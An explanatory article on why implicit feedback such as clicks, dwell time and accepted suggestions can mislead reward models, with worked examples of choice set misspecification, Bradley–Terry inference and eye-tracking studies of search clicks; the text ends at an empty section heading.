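# Why clicks and other user behaviour can mislead reward models about what people want

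## Reading preferences from behaviour

Companies train recommender systems, search engines and AI chatbots partly on records of what users do, such as which links they click, how long they spend on a page and which answers they copy. This practice is based on the idea that people's actions show what they like, which is often true. But the idea fails when someone picks an option only because the one they wanted was missing, hidden or out of reach. A system that learns from that choice will offer more of what the person merely put up with.

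Suppose a user wants a two-sentence reply from a chatbot, but the chatbot offers two drafts, one four paragraphs long and the other two pages. The user picks the four paragraphs, and the company logs a choice in favour of a medium-length answer. The entry is accurate, but it omits the short answer the user wanted, because the chatbot never offered it. An engineer with thousands of such entries could easily conclude that people prefer medium-length answers.

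### Why companies learn from behaviour

The logged choice is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a system records during use and that its makers treat as a sign of preference. Examples include clicks, dwell time (how long a person stays on an item), copying and retrying. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a survey answer or a verdict on which of two outputs is better. If the chatbot had asked which draft was better, the same click would have been explicit feedback, but the short answer would still have been missing from the comparison. Authors draw the line between the two kinds in different places. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the heart reactions on Meta's chatbot implicit signals, but they are explicit by the definition above, because a user has to press and hold a message and then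 pick the heart, which is a deliberate judgement.

Companies rely on implicit feedback mainly because users seldom give explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users provide it, and adds that those who do often hold extreme opinions. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. By contrast, the code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that guesses the programmer's next edit, and the company learns which suggestions programmers accept without having to ask them. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). Asking for feedback also demands extra effort from users, as *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) points out, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) warns that it can be disruptive.

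Implicit feedback carries information about preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. When workers compared two answers side by side, a model given only the text predicted the preferred one about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. However, the test covered only preferences between the two answers shown, so it could not detect whether a worker wanted a different answer.

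Another reason for relying on behaviour is predictive accuracy. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), industry has largely dropped ratings from recommender systems because they predict user behaviour less well. But past clicks will naturally predict clicks better than ratings do, so it doesn't follow that clicks are the better guide to what people want.

### From logged choices to a trained system

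A reward model is a learned function that scores outputs by predicting how much people will want them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two-stage procedure. Engineers first collect prompt-response pairs and users' reactions to them, and adjust the reward model until its scores fit those reactions. They then have a language model generate new responses, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its original version.

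For Meta's system, Han and colleagues took a million examples from live conversations, marked whether each response had received a heart, and trained a model to estimate how likely a response was to get one. They then used this estimate as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety, to train a much larger chatbot.

The second stage involves no users. It trains the language model using only the scores, so any mistake in the scores becomes part of the training target.

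Some companies turn behaviour directly into reward, without a separate reward model. As a simplified example, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an accepted code suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A system that maximises this reward will show a suggestion whenever its estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward is the same whether a programmer is delighted with a suggestion or accepts a mediocre one because it beats typing everything by hand.

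### The Boltzmann choice formula

To get from choices to scores, a learner needs some assumption about how people choose. The most common one is Boltzmann choice, named after a formula of the same shape in physics. It treats people as choosing better options more often, but not always:

P(choose i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Here u_i is the value of option i to the person, and the sum runs over the choice set, which is every option j the person was actually choosing among. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies each value by a coefficient β, which represents how reliably people pick the better option. When β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. The formula above has no separate β because the scale of the values already includes it.

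With only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(choose i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two equally good options each get half the choices. A gap of 1 in value gives the better option 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to work by Zermelo in 1929 on playing strength and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Reward models for chatbots use the same equation, with a neural network supplying the value of each response.

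Under the formula, choices reveal only differences in value, and only among the options in the sum. Adding 5 to every u multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so two excellent drafts and two poor ones can produce identical choices. Choices also can't show the value of an option that was never offered. *ResponseRank* (2025) states more generally that a learner can make meaningful comparisons only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. A neural network returns a score for any text, including a short answer that nobody offered, but that score is extrapolated from the lengths users did see and may be too high or too low.

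The outside option is what a user gets by choosing nothing on offer, for example by closing the chatbot and looking the answer up. It adds one more term, exp(u_0), to the sum in the formula. If the log includes the people who left, the learner can compare each draft with leaving, which is more informative than comparing the drafts only with each other. But the value of leaving differs between people, so a student with an essay due at midnight will accept a draft that someone with a free afternoon would close.

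In the Boltzmann formula, the ratio between the chances of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, which matters when options are missing. Fang and colleagues note that critics find this too restrictive, and they mention a standard counterexample. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take the car or a red bus. If an otherwise identical blue bus is added, the formula gives each vehicle a third of the trips, but common sense says the two buses would split the red bus's original half. Answers of different lengths may well behave the same way. A short answer would probably have drawn mostly people who chose the medium one, so leaving it out could have affected even the measured gap between medium and long.

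### Revealed preference and what it needs

Reading preferences from behaviour relies on the idea of revealed preference, that what people choose shows what they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 and contrasts it with stated preference, which researchers learn by asking people.

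AI companies now openly infer what users want from their behaviour. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, calls users "the most faithful verifiers" of coding agents and trains on their comments and behaviour because the signal comes directly from the person who holds the intent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for a coding model. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. The argument is sound, but it depends on that condition, and a choice shows what someone wants only if several things are true at once.

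To infer preferences from a person's choices, the learner has to know what options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that can't observe the options may get them wrong and draw worse conclusions about reward. *Choice via AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI recommends options on a person's behalf but may misinterpret which options the person has. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that revealed preferences are reliable only about choices people actually encounter in life, a limit that remains even when the learner knows the options.

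A choice reveals a preference only if the user also saw the options and noticed how they differed. Someone who never changes a setting three menus deep may not know it exists. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, makes the same point about quality. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few readers catch. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would give the two answers about the same reward in both cases.

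Then the user must be choosing for the benefit of the item in front of them, and not to influence what comes next. And the choice has to match the user's considered wishes, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. (Whether everyone has a settled preference of this kind, waiting for someone to measure it, is a separate question.)

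### Accommodation, impulse, strategy and noise

The literature has no settled name for what the user with the medium draft did, but "accommodation" fits. It means behaviour a person adopts because the option they would prefer is missing, unseen, too costly or not believed possible. Any of the four can affect a user who wants short answers. The chatbot may have no brief mode, may have one that the user never found, or may offer it only with a subscription. Or the user may have decided that chatbots ramble and no longer think of asking for less.

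People can also act on impulse, even when a better option is available. Someone who means to go to sleep might see a furious argument between two celebrities and read all of it. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* observes that many people deplore how heated online debate is and still engage with posts that provoke outrage. It lists a lack of viable alternatives and giving in to impulse as separate possible explanations. Offering better options would help a person who lacks them, but might do nothing for one who cannot resist the impulse.

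Strategic behaviour means acting to change what an algorithm will show later. Li and colleagues illustrate it with Ariela, a design student whose feed on the video app Douyin has become repetitive. She quickly skips the kind of videos she normally enjoys, hoping the app will offer something else. A learning algorithm that treats skips as a sign of dislike will wrongly infer that she dislikes these videos.

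Random noise is a thumb that lands on the wrong link.

### Why more data removes only the noise

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) observes that methods for learning preferences typically assume people have consistent preferences and report them with some random error. If random error were the only problem, collecting more data would solve it. Suppose two drafts have true Bradley-Terry scores that differ by 1, so that people choose the better one 73% of the time. The observed share will typically be off by about 4 percentage points in a sample of 100 choices, and by about 0.4 in a sample of 10,000. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) reports that Dykstra proved in 1960 that Bradley-Terry estimates converge on the true values as the number of comparisons between every pair grows. Errors that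 the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for do bias the results. If 5% of taps hit the wrong draft, regardless of which one the user meant to choose, the long-run share drops from 73% to about 71%, though the better draft stays ahead.

Averaging works because random errors point in both directions and cancel out, but errors from accommodation all point the same way. Every user who wanted a short answer and found none adds to the count for some other length, so ten times as many users add ten times as many of these errors. Impulse also pulls many people towards the same sort of content. Errors from strategic behaviour could partly cancel, because some users skip what they like while others click on what they hardly care about. But users who share a theory of how the algorithm works will tend to distort the log in the same way.

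Xing gives a small example in which unlimited data produce the wrong ranking. Three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Most people choose the better answer in every pair, but they notice the difference between B and C easily and the advantages of A only faintly. Measured in log odds, which equal the gap in value in a Bradley-Terry model, A leads B by a small amount ε, A leads C by ε, and B leads C by 5ε. No set of scores can match all three gaps, because A's lead over C would have to equal the sum of the other two. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0 for C, about 2.7ε for A and about 3.3ε for B. B ranks first although a majority preferred A to it, and a larger sample only increases the statistical confidence in this wrong ranking.

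A more flexible model would not solve this either. Xing proves that any set of values could have produced exactly the same choices, given some combination of attention and default habits. Likewise, the log of medium answers could come from people who like medium answers or from people who want short ones but have never been able to choose them.

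## How missing options mislead a reward learner

If no short answers were on offer, the log can't show whether users like medium answers or only put up with them, even when the learner correctly accounts for the missing option. If the learner's assumptions about what was on offer are wrong, it may settle on the wrong explanation and assign it a higher probability with every choice. This mismatch between the options the learner assumes and the options the person had is called choice set misspecification.

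### How the choice set enters the calculation

Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational implicit choice, treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices that carry information about reward. An engineer has to specify the choice set, which is the options the person could choose from, and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour that the learner can score. Suppose a person switches off a moving robot. The choice set contains pressing the switch and doing nothing, and the grounding function translates these into the robot standing still and carrying on. Pressing the switch is evidence that the person preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do.

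When a researcher shows someone two robot movements and asks which is better, the researcher knows what the options were. For most behaviour, the engineer has to guess the options. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person demonstrating a task chose from every possible path through it. This generous assumption is still common. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it for demonstrations, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a demonstrator could have taken any action at each step.

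The learner then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β u_θ(c)) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(β u_θ(c′))

Here θ is a hypothesis about what the person values, P(θ) is its probability before the choice, c is the option the person chose and C is the choice set. The fraction is the Boltzmann formula with the values that θ assigns to the options. The ∝ sign means the learner rescales the results so that the probabilities of all hypotheses add up to 1.

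The choice set affects only the sum in the denominator. Adding an option makes the sum larger and the observed choice less probable, especially under hypotheses that rate the added option far above the others. So if the learner includes an option that the person never had, it treats their failure to choose it as evidence that they didn't want it.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts at a supermarket. The shop stocks two packs, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking one that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

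### The short answer nobody offered

The chatbot user who wants a short answer but sees only a medium draft and a long one makes it possible to put numbers on the mistake. Suppose the learner is considering two hypotheses and starts out thinking them equally likely. In one, which is true, the user wants short answers most. In the other, the user wants medium answers most. With β set to 1, the figures are:

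| | User wants short (true) | User wants medium (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of short, medium, long | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Chance of choosing medium from the two real drafts | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of choosing medium if all three were on offer | 24% | 58% |

When the user chooses medium, a learner with information about the two drafts correctly learns nothing about short answers, because that choice was equally probable under both hypotheses.

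A learner that assumes all three lengths were available divides 0.245 by 0.576 and multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by the result, 0.425. After one choice, it gives the false hypothesis a probability of 70%. After five choices, the odds of the true hypothesis are 0.425 to the fifth power, or about 1 to 72, and the learner gives the false hypothesis a probability of 98.6%. After ten choices, that probability is 99.98%.

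The learner is misled just as much when the user picks the long draft. If all three lengths were on offer, as the learner assumes, the chance of choosing long would be 9% for a user who wants short answers and 21% for one who wants medium ones, so the ratio is again 0.425. Only choosing the short answer would raise the learner's odds that the user wants short answers, and that option isn't available.

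Real reward models consider far more than two hypotheses, but the extra flexibility doesn't help. If the learner can give the short answer any value, the best fit pushes that value down without limit, because every user appears to have rejected it. The learner still estimates the gap between medium and long correctly, as long as it scores each length separately. However, reward models usually score features that many answers share, so the error can spread from one answer to others.

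Suppose the learner assumes that each step up in length, from short to medium or from medium to long, changes an answer's value by the same amount. The true amount is −1. Users offered the two real drafts choose medium 73% of the time and long 27% of the time, and a learner that knows the options recovers the −1 exactly. A learner that assumes all three lengths were on offer sees that people picked longer-than-average answers, and its best estimate is about +0.41. It has concluded from the behaviour of people who want short answers that they like length, and a chatbot trained on its scores would write as much as it could. (This reversal depends on users choosing the long draft now and then. If they always chose medium, the estimate would be zero.)

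### Five ways to be wrong about the options

Freedman and colleagues sort these mistakes by comparing the options the learner assumes the person had with those the person really had, and by where the best option lies. They set aside cases in which the person picks something the learner assumed was impossible, and recommend that the learner then fall back on some safe behaviour.

The remaining cases form five classes: A1, A2, A3, B2 and B3. A means that both the learner's set and the person's real set contain the option the person would like best, and B means that only the learner's set does. The number is 1 if the learner's set only leaves out real options, 2 if it only adds options the person doesn't have, and 3 if it does both. There is no B1 because in every B case the learner's set includes an option the person doesn't have.

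| Class | Best option | Assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In both sets | Smaller than the real set | 0.04 |
| A2 | In both sets | Larger than the real set | −0.04 |
| A3 | In both sets | Partly overlaps the real set | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the assumed set | Larger than the real set | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only in the assumed set | Partly overlaps the real set | 2.06 |

The short-answer case belongs to B2 because the short answer is the best option and the learner's set contains it along with both real drafts, but the user doesn't have it. Since the set includes everything the user could do, no choice will ever look impossible, and the learner will never get a warning that its set is wrong.

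Freedman and colleagues got the regret figures from simulations in four gridworlds, which are simple maps for testing learning algorithms. Each map has 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. A robot starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 moves to reach a goal in the bottom right. The reward depends on how much lava the robot crosses, how long it takes and whether it reaches the goal, which is worth 2 points. The learner is given the goal's value but has to infer how the person feels about lava and time.

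For each class, the researchers generated six pairs of real and assumed sets on every map, or 24 cases in all. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their real set. The learner interpreted this demonstration once with the real set and once with the assumed set, and planned a route from each interpretation. Regret is the true reward of the route planned with the real set minus that of the route planned with the assumed set. It is negative when assuming the wrong set happens to produce a better route.

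The median regret was 0 in every class, so the mistake often had no effect on the robot's route. The averages for the B classes reflect a minority of bad cases. The worst case in B3 had a regret of 24.7, as much as missing the goal a dozen times, and it accounts for half of that class's average. The simulations show that B3 can go badly wrong, but 24 cases per class are too few to estimate the average harm reliably.

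The simulated people were also unrealistic. They always picked the best of their available paths, which the researchers had drawn at random. In a further experiment on a fifth map, Freedman and colleagues gave the person a plausible blind spot by having them consider only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best path avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so the person demonstrated a long path through lava. The learner assumed the person had considered and rejected the better path, and the regret was 0.67.

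### How a learner can infer the opposite

B3 is so much worse than B2 because the person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a person who dislikes both lava and delay has only two poor paths and chooses the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the learner's B3 set is shorter and has less lava, so the learner infers that the person enjoys both lava and delay.

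A B2 set can't produce this result from the same demonstration, because it must include the person's other path, which crosses even more lava. In the example, the learner with a B2 set correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but it still wrongly inferred that they liked taking a long time.

The same thing could happen to the chatbot company if its log recorded the wrong drafts. Suppose the user saw medium and long, but the log lists short and medium. A user who picks medium appears to have chosen the longest answer available. With the two hypotheses above, each such choice multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 0.37, slightly worse than the 0.425 in the B2 case. But here the company has some chance of noticing the error, because about a quarter of the time the user will pick the long draft, which the log doesn't list.

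### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is exactly zero under certain conditions. The two main conditions are that the person would pick the same thing from the real set of options as from the set the learner assumes, and that the two sets are equally likely to occur with their roles swapped.

To prove this, suppose the person has set X and the learner assumes set Y. The regret is the reward the learner would earn by interpreting the choice with X, minus the reward it earns by interpreting it with Y. If the sets are swapped, the person still makes the same choice, so the same two rewards are subtracted in the opposite order and the regret changes sign. If both arrangements are equally common, the regrets average out to zero. The change of sign is why the simulated figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images.

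A user who likes medium answers best and always picks their favourite meets the condition about choices, because they pick medium whether or not a short answer is available. If the learner wrongly assumes that this user rejected a short answer, each choice moves it towards the truth about them, by the same factor that misled it about the user who wanted short answers.

Accommodation by definition breaks the condition that the person would make the same choice from either set of options. The user who wants a short answer picks a medium one only because no short one is available. Swapping the actual and assumed sets would change that choice, and no mirror-image case cancels the harm. The condition about swapping is also doubtful, because engineers who assume that people could choose anything will overestimate what was available far more often than they underestimate it.

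### Should a learner assume a large choice set?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to err towards assuming a large set of options, because regret in the simulations was slightly negative in A2 and very high in B3. This advice does harm in the short-answer case. A learner that assumes only the two real drafts were available makes no mistake. A learner that assumes the medium draft was the only option learns nothing, since anyone with one option will take it. The learner goes wrong only when it adds the short answer to the set, and the error gets worse as the set grows. With two unseen short drafts instead of one, the factor falls from 0.425 to 0.31.

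The advice makes sense if the assumed set already includes the option the person lacks. Adding the rest of the person's real options then turns a B3 case into a B2 case, which was much less harmful in the gridworlds. But when people are accommodating, a larger set is also more likely to include the option they would have preferred.

Economists have studied the same problem in shopping data and reached a different conclusion. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, show that adding unavailable options to a Boltzmann model (which economists call a logit) biases the estimates, while leaving out available ones need not. The mistaken model's probability for a choice equals the correct probability multiplied by π, the probability that someone choosing from the assumed set would pick an option that was really available.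 In the short-answer case, π is 0.335 if the user wants short answers and 0.788 if they want medium ones, and dividing the first by the second gives the 0.425. The learner therefore gives too much weight to hypotheses under which the user likes the available options.

Crawford and colleagues measured the bias in simulations with 1,000 shoppers, who each made ten choices from up to five products. The shoppers' true sensitivity to a product feature was 2. When 10% of them were missing one product at random and the model assumed they had all five, the estimate fell to about 1.78. When 10% were missing a favourite that was much better than their next choice, the estimate fell to 1.26. This second case is the closest to accommodation, and it biased the estimate considerably even though only a small share of shoppers were affected.

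A more flexible model allows tastes to vary between shoppers. In the case of the missing favourites, it estimated the average taste almost perfectly but also estimated large differences between shoppers, although the simulated shoppers all had identical tastes. Those apparent differences in taste came from differences in what the shoppers could buy.

Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that leaving out real options is safe only if the way the researcher selects the smaller set doesn't favour particular choices, or if the model corrects for this. Suppose users see a short, a medium and a long answer, and for each choice an engineer keeps only the chosen answer and the longest rejected one. The short answer will then appear in the data only when someone has chosen it, so it will seem to win every comparison.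 Crawford and colleagues (2022), in their *Correction*, accept that their original condition was insufficient and add a symmetry requirement.

In robotics, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) argue in *I Know What You Meant* that a learner should assume the person had a small set of options. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are difficult, and the person's best attempt spills some. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement will infer that they wanted to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person always chooses their best option, overestimating the set of options can make a learner certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating it can at worst teach the learner nothing.

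Jonnavittula and Losey's proof also implies that assuming too many options makes a learner overconfident. The short-answer case fits this, but in the gridworlds of Freedman and colleagues, learners that assumed too many options tended to be underconfident. Part of the difference may be that the proof relies on a learner that treats people as perfectly rational, while the gridworld learner allowed for some error. Either way, low confidence is not a dependable sign that an option is missing.

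Jonnavittula and Losey's method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as a noisier version or one that needs fewer joystick commands. Most of these spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Ten students taught a robot arm three tasks, and this method estimated what they wanted more accurately than one that assumed they could have demonstrated anything. However, the researchers designed all three tasks so that people couldn't do what they intended. If someone had tilted the cup on purpose, the method could have wrongly inferred that they wanted it upright. Similarly, a learner that compares medium answers only with longer ones will conclude that users prefer shorter answers, which is true of some users but not of those who are happy with medium ones.

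### How accurate a model of people has to be

A wrong choice set is one of many ways a learner's model of people can be wrong, and no model will be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Such cases are contrived, however, and under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged how the world works, and on data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The inferred reward was more accurate when the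 model matched the players better.

This guarantee is encouraging for engineers who can improve their models step by step, but it offers little protection against missing options. It assumes that people's behaviour responds to every part of the reward the learner is trying to infer. A user who has no short answer to choose behaves the same way however much they value short answers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that preference. The error in the model is also not small, since the learner that assumes three drafts gives each of the user's choices only a third of its real probability.

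Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in its model of human behaviour a reward learner can tolerate, even with unlimited data. One requirement is that the model must be able to produce people's actual pattern of choices. A missing option violates this because the user chooses it 0% of the time, while the Boltzmann formula gives every option with a finite value some chance of being chosen.

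In later work, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that some errors matter much more than others. A Boltzmann learner can be wrong about β by any amount and still rank behaviours correctly. But if it is even slightly wrong about how heavily people discount the future, it may infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one. They also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still give opposite rankings of all courses of action. These worst-case results cover all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance might make them less severe.

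A learner's model of a person can be wrong about what the person notices, which is close to being wrong about the choice set. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person on a map with a modest reward nearby and a larger one further off. The person heads for the nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see the other. A Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than irrationality the learner knew about.

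A newer proposal, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), varies β with the context so that comparisons likely to be biased count for less. In the short-answer case, this would only slow the learner down. With β halved to 0.5, the learner would assign the falsehood a probability of 87% after five choices instead of 98.6%. Stopping the error completely would require setting β to zero, and the learner would then learn nothing from anyone's choices.

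Two other recent papers help explain why this problem is hard to solve. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that a stricter model of human behaviour narrows the range of rewards that fit the data, but if the model is wrong, the error is larger and its size is unknown. The learner that assumed three drafts narrowed the range in this way without accounting for the risk. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in situations where human feedback is misleading. It proves that a learner with a limited number of questions can't reliably tell the two worlds apart unless it can direct questions to those situations.

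The newest guarantee, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their goal or more erratic than the learner expects. It holds only if some reward close to the true one would explain their behaviour. If the learner wrongly assumes that people could have chosen a short answer, a reward would have to make short answers terrible to explain why they never did. That reward is far from the true one, so the guarantee does not apply. Practical tests have a similar gap. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that combines several types of feedback, was tested with noisier people and with a wrong estimate of how readily they intervene to stop a robot, but not with a wrong assumption about which options people had.

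### Evidence from real choices

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs and simulated people, but data on real purchases suggest that people often choose from fewer options than are available to them. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examined households' choice of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Its model could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if they had considered only some of the deductibles on offer. The researchers couldn't observe what the households considered, so this figure depends on their assumption that people weigh risks as standard economic theory describes.

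Allowing for unseen options can also change which product appears to be the favourite. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimated the share of sales each of five brands would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, a model that took each buyer's choice set (the brands they considered) as known ranked brand K first with 29% and brand O fourth with 17%. A model that allowed for unobserved choice sets ranked O first with 50% and K fourth with 10%.

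## Clicks, reading time and navigation when the options are poor

Purchase records show what people bought but seldom what they looked at beforehand. A researcher studying a search engine can rearrange a page of results without telling users, then record which links they read and which they click. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) did this with Google in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* and found that people click on worse links when the better ones are hard to reach.

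### A page of results in reverse order

The researchers asked students to answer ten questions using Google, starting with any query they liked. For five questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and for the rest they had to find a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

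In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates saw Google's ordinary results, and the tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. The second phase added 22 students, and software between the browser and Google changed the results for some of them. Of the 16 with usable data, six saw the normal ranking, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page (usually ten results) in reverse order. None of them suspected any tampering. Separate judges then read each result's abstract (its title, snippet and address) and ranked the abstracts by how promising they looked, giving the best a relevance rank of 1.

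The students with reversed pages read significantly more abstracts and clicked further down the page, at position 4.03 on average instead of 2.66. But when they clicked in the top five positions, they chose less relevant links, with an average relevance rank of 3.27, compared with 2.67 on the normal and swapped pages combined. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query compared with 0.80 on normal pages.

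Joachims and colleagues call this effect quality bias, meaning that people click on less relevant links as the results as a whole get worse. It is direct evidence of accommodation, because all the students had the same ten questions and those with reversed pages were looking for the same things as the rest. The better links were still on the page, but they were harder to find near the bottom, and some students settled for a link that others passed over.

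A learner that treats every click as an endorsement would detect very little of this. The reversed pages still received 80% as many clicks per query as the normal ones, and the log records a click on a poor link the same way as a click on a good one. The 20% drop in clicks could alert an engineer to the problem, but only one who also records queries without clicks and knows the click rate when the ranking was good.

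The samples were very small, with only five students providing the data for the reversed pages. One person's clicks tend to resemble each other, so these clicks are weaker evidence than the same number from many people would be. The difference in relevance rank was statistically significant, but the researchers reported no test for the drop in clicks. They also counted only clicks in the top five positions, which left out the good links that students found by scrolling down, so the gap between 3.27 and 2.67 overstates how much worse the students did overall.

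### Trust in the ranking

The students looked at the first and second abstracts almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. The first result may have been better, so Joachims and colleagues compared the clicks with the judges' rankings, using the cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two links. On normal pages, when the judges preferred the first link, 19 of 20 clicks went to it. When they preferred the second, only 2 of 7 clicks went to it. On swapped pages, the judges often preferred the second link, which Google had originally put first, but 10 of 17 clicks in those cases still went to the top link. The researchers call this trust bias, because the students seemed to rely on Google to put the best link first.

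With trust bias, unlike accommodation, the user can see a better link but passes it over because of its position. This can be sensible, since an abstract only hints at what a page contains and Google's ranking usually adds some information. Correcting for trust bias requires knowing how many extra clicks a position attracts, while correcting for accommodation requires knowing what else the user could have chosen and how much effort that would have taken. Both effects probably influenced clicks on the reversed pages, where the worst links occupied the most trusted positions, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

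The eye tracker also showed that people consider few options. Before clicking on the top link, students had looked at the second abstract 57% of the time, the third 30% and the sixth only 4%. Adding up the shares for the first six positions gives an average of about two abstracts viewed. A learner that treats such a click as a choice among all ten results makes the same mistake as the robot that assumed the supermarket shopper had noticed both packs of peanuts.

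### Comparing a click with the links above it

Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are a reasonable measure of which of two links is better, but a poor measure of whether either is good. Their rule treats a clicked link as better than every unclicked link above it. If a user clicks on links 1, 3 and 5, then 3 counts as better than 2, and 5 as better than both 2 and 4. The students mostly read from the top down, so they had usually seen the links they skipped. A click on the top link produces no comparison. The rule avoids much of the trust bias because it produces a comparison only when a user skips a link and clicks one below it.

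In the first phase, the comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would match 50% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. On reversed pages, the comparisons matched 83.0% of the time, so a bad ranking didn't make the rule noticeably less accurate. When the judges rated the pages themselves and not just the abstracts, the rule matched their preferences 78.2% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time.

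Another rule that Joachims and colleagues tested shows that a high score can be misleading. The rule assumes that a clicked link is better than the unclicked link just below it, and it agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time in the first phase. But it would have scored 62.4% even if users had always clicked the first link without reading the results, because Google's order already tended to match the judges'. When the results were shown in reverse order, the rule's score fell to 70.0%.

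Even the better rule can't show whether any of the results were good. It was about as accurate on the reversed pages as elsewhere, although the students using those pages clicked less and chose worse links near the top. Link 5 can be better than link 4 even when both are useless, so the learner can improve the order of the links but can't learn from these comparisons that users need different ones. Propensity weighting gives extra weight to clicks on links that people are unlikely to see, but it can't help with a link that nobody could see.

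Every comparison the rule produces favours a lower link over a higher one, so reversing the order of the links on a page would satisfy all the comparisons from that page. Engineers who use the rule need other evidence for the existing order, or the learner may make a good ranking worse.

### What a long visit can mean

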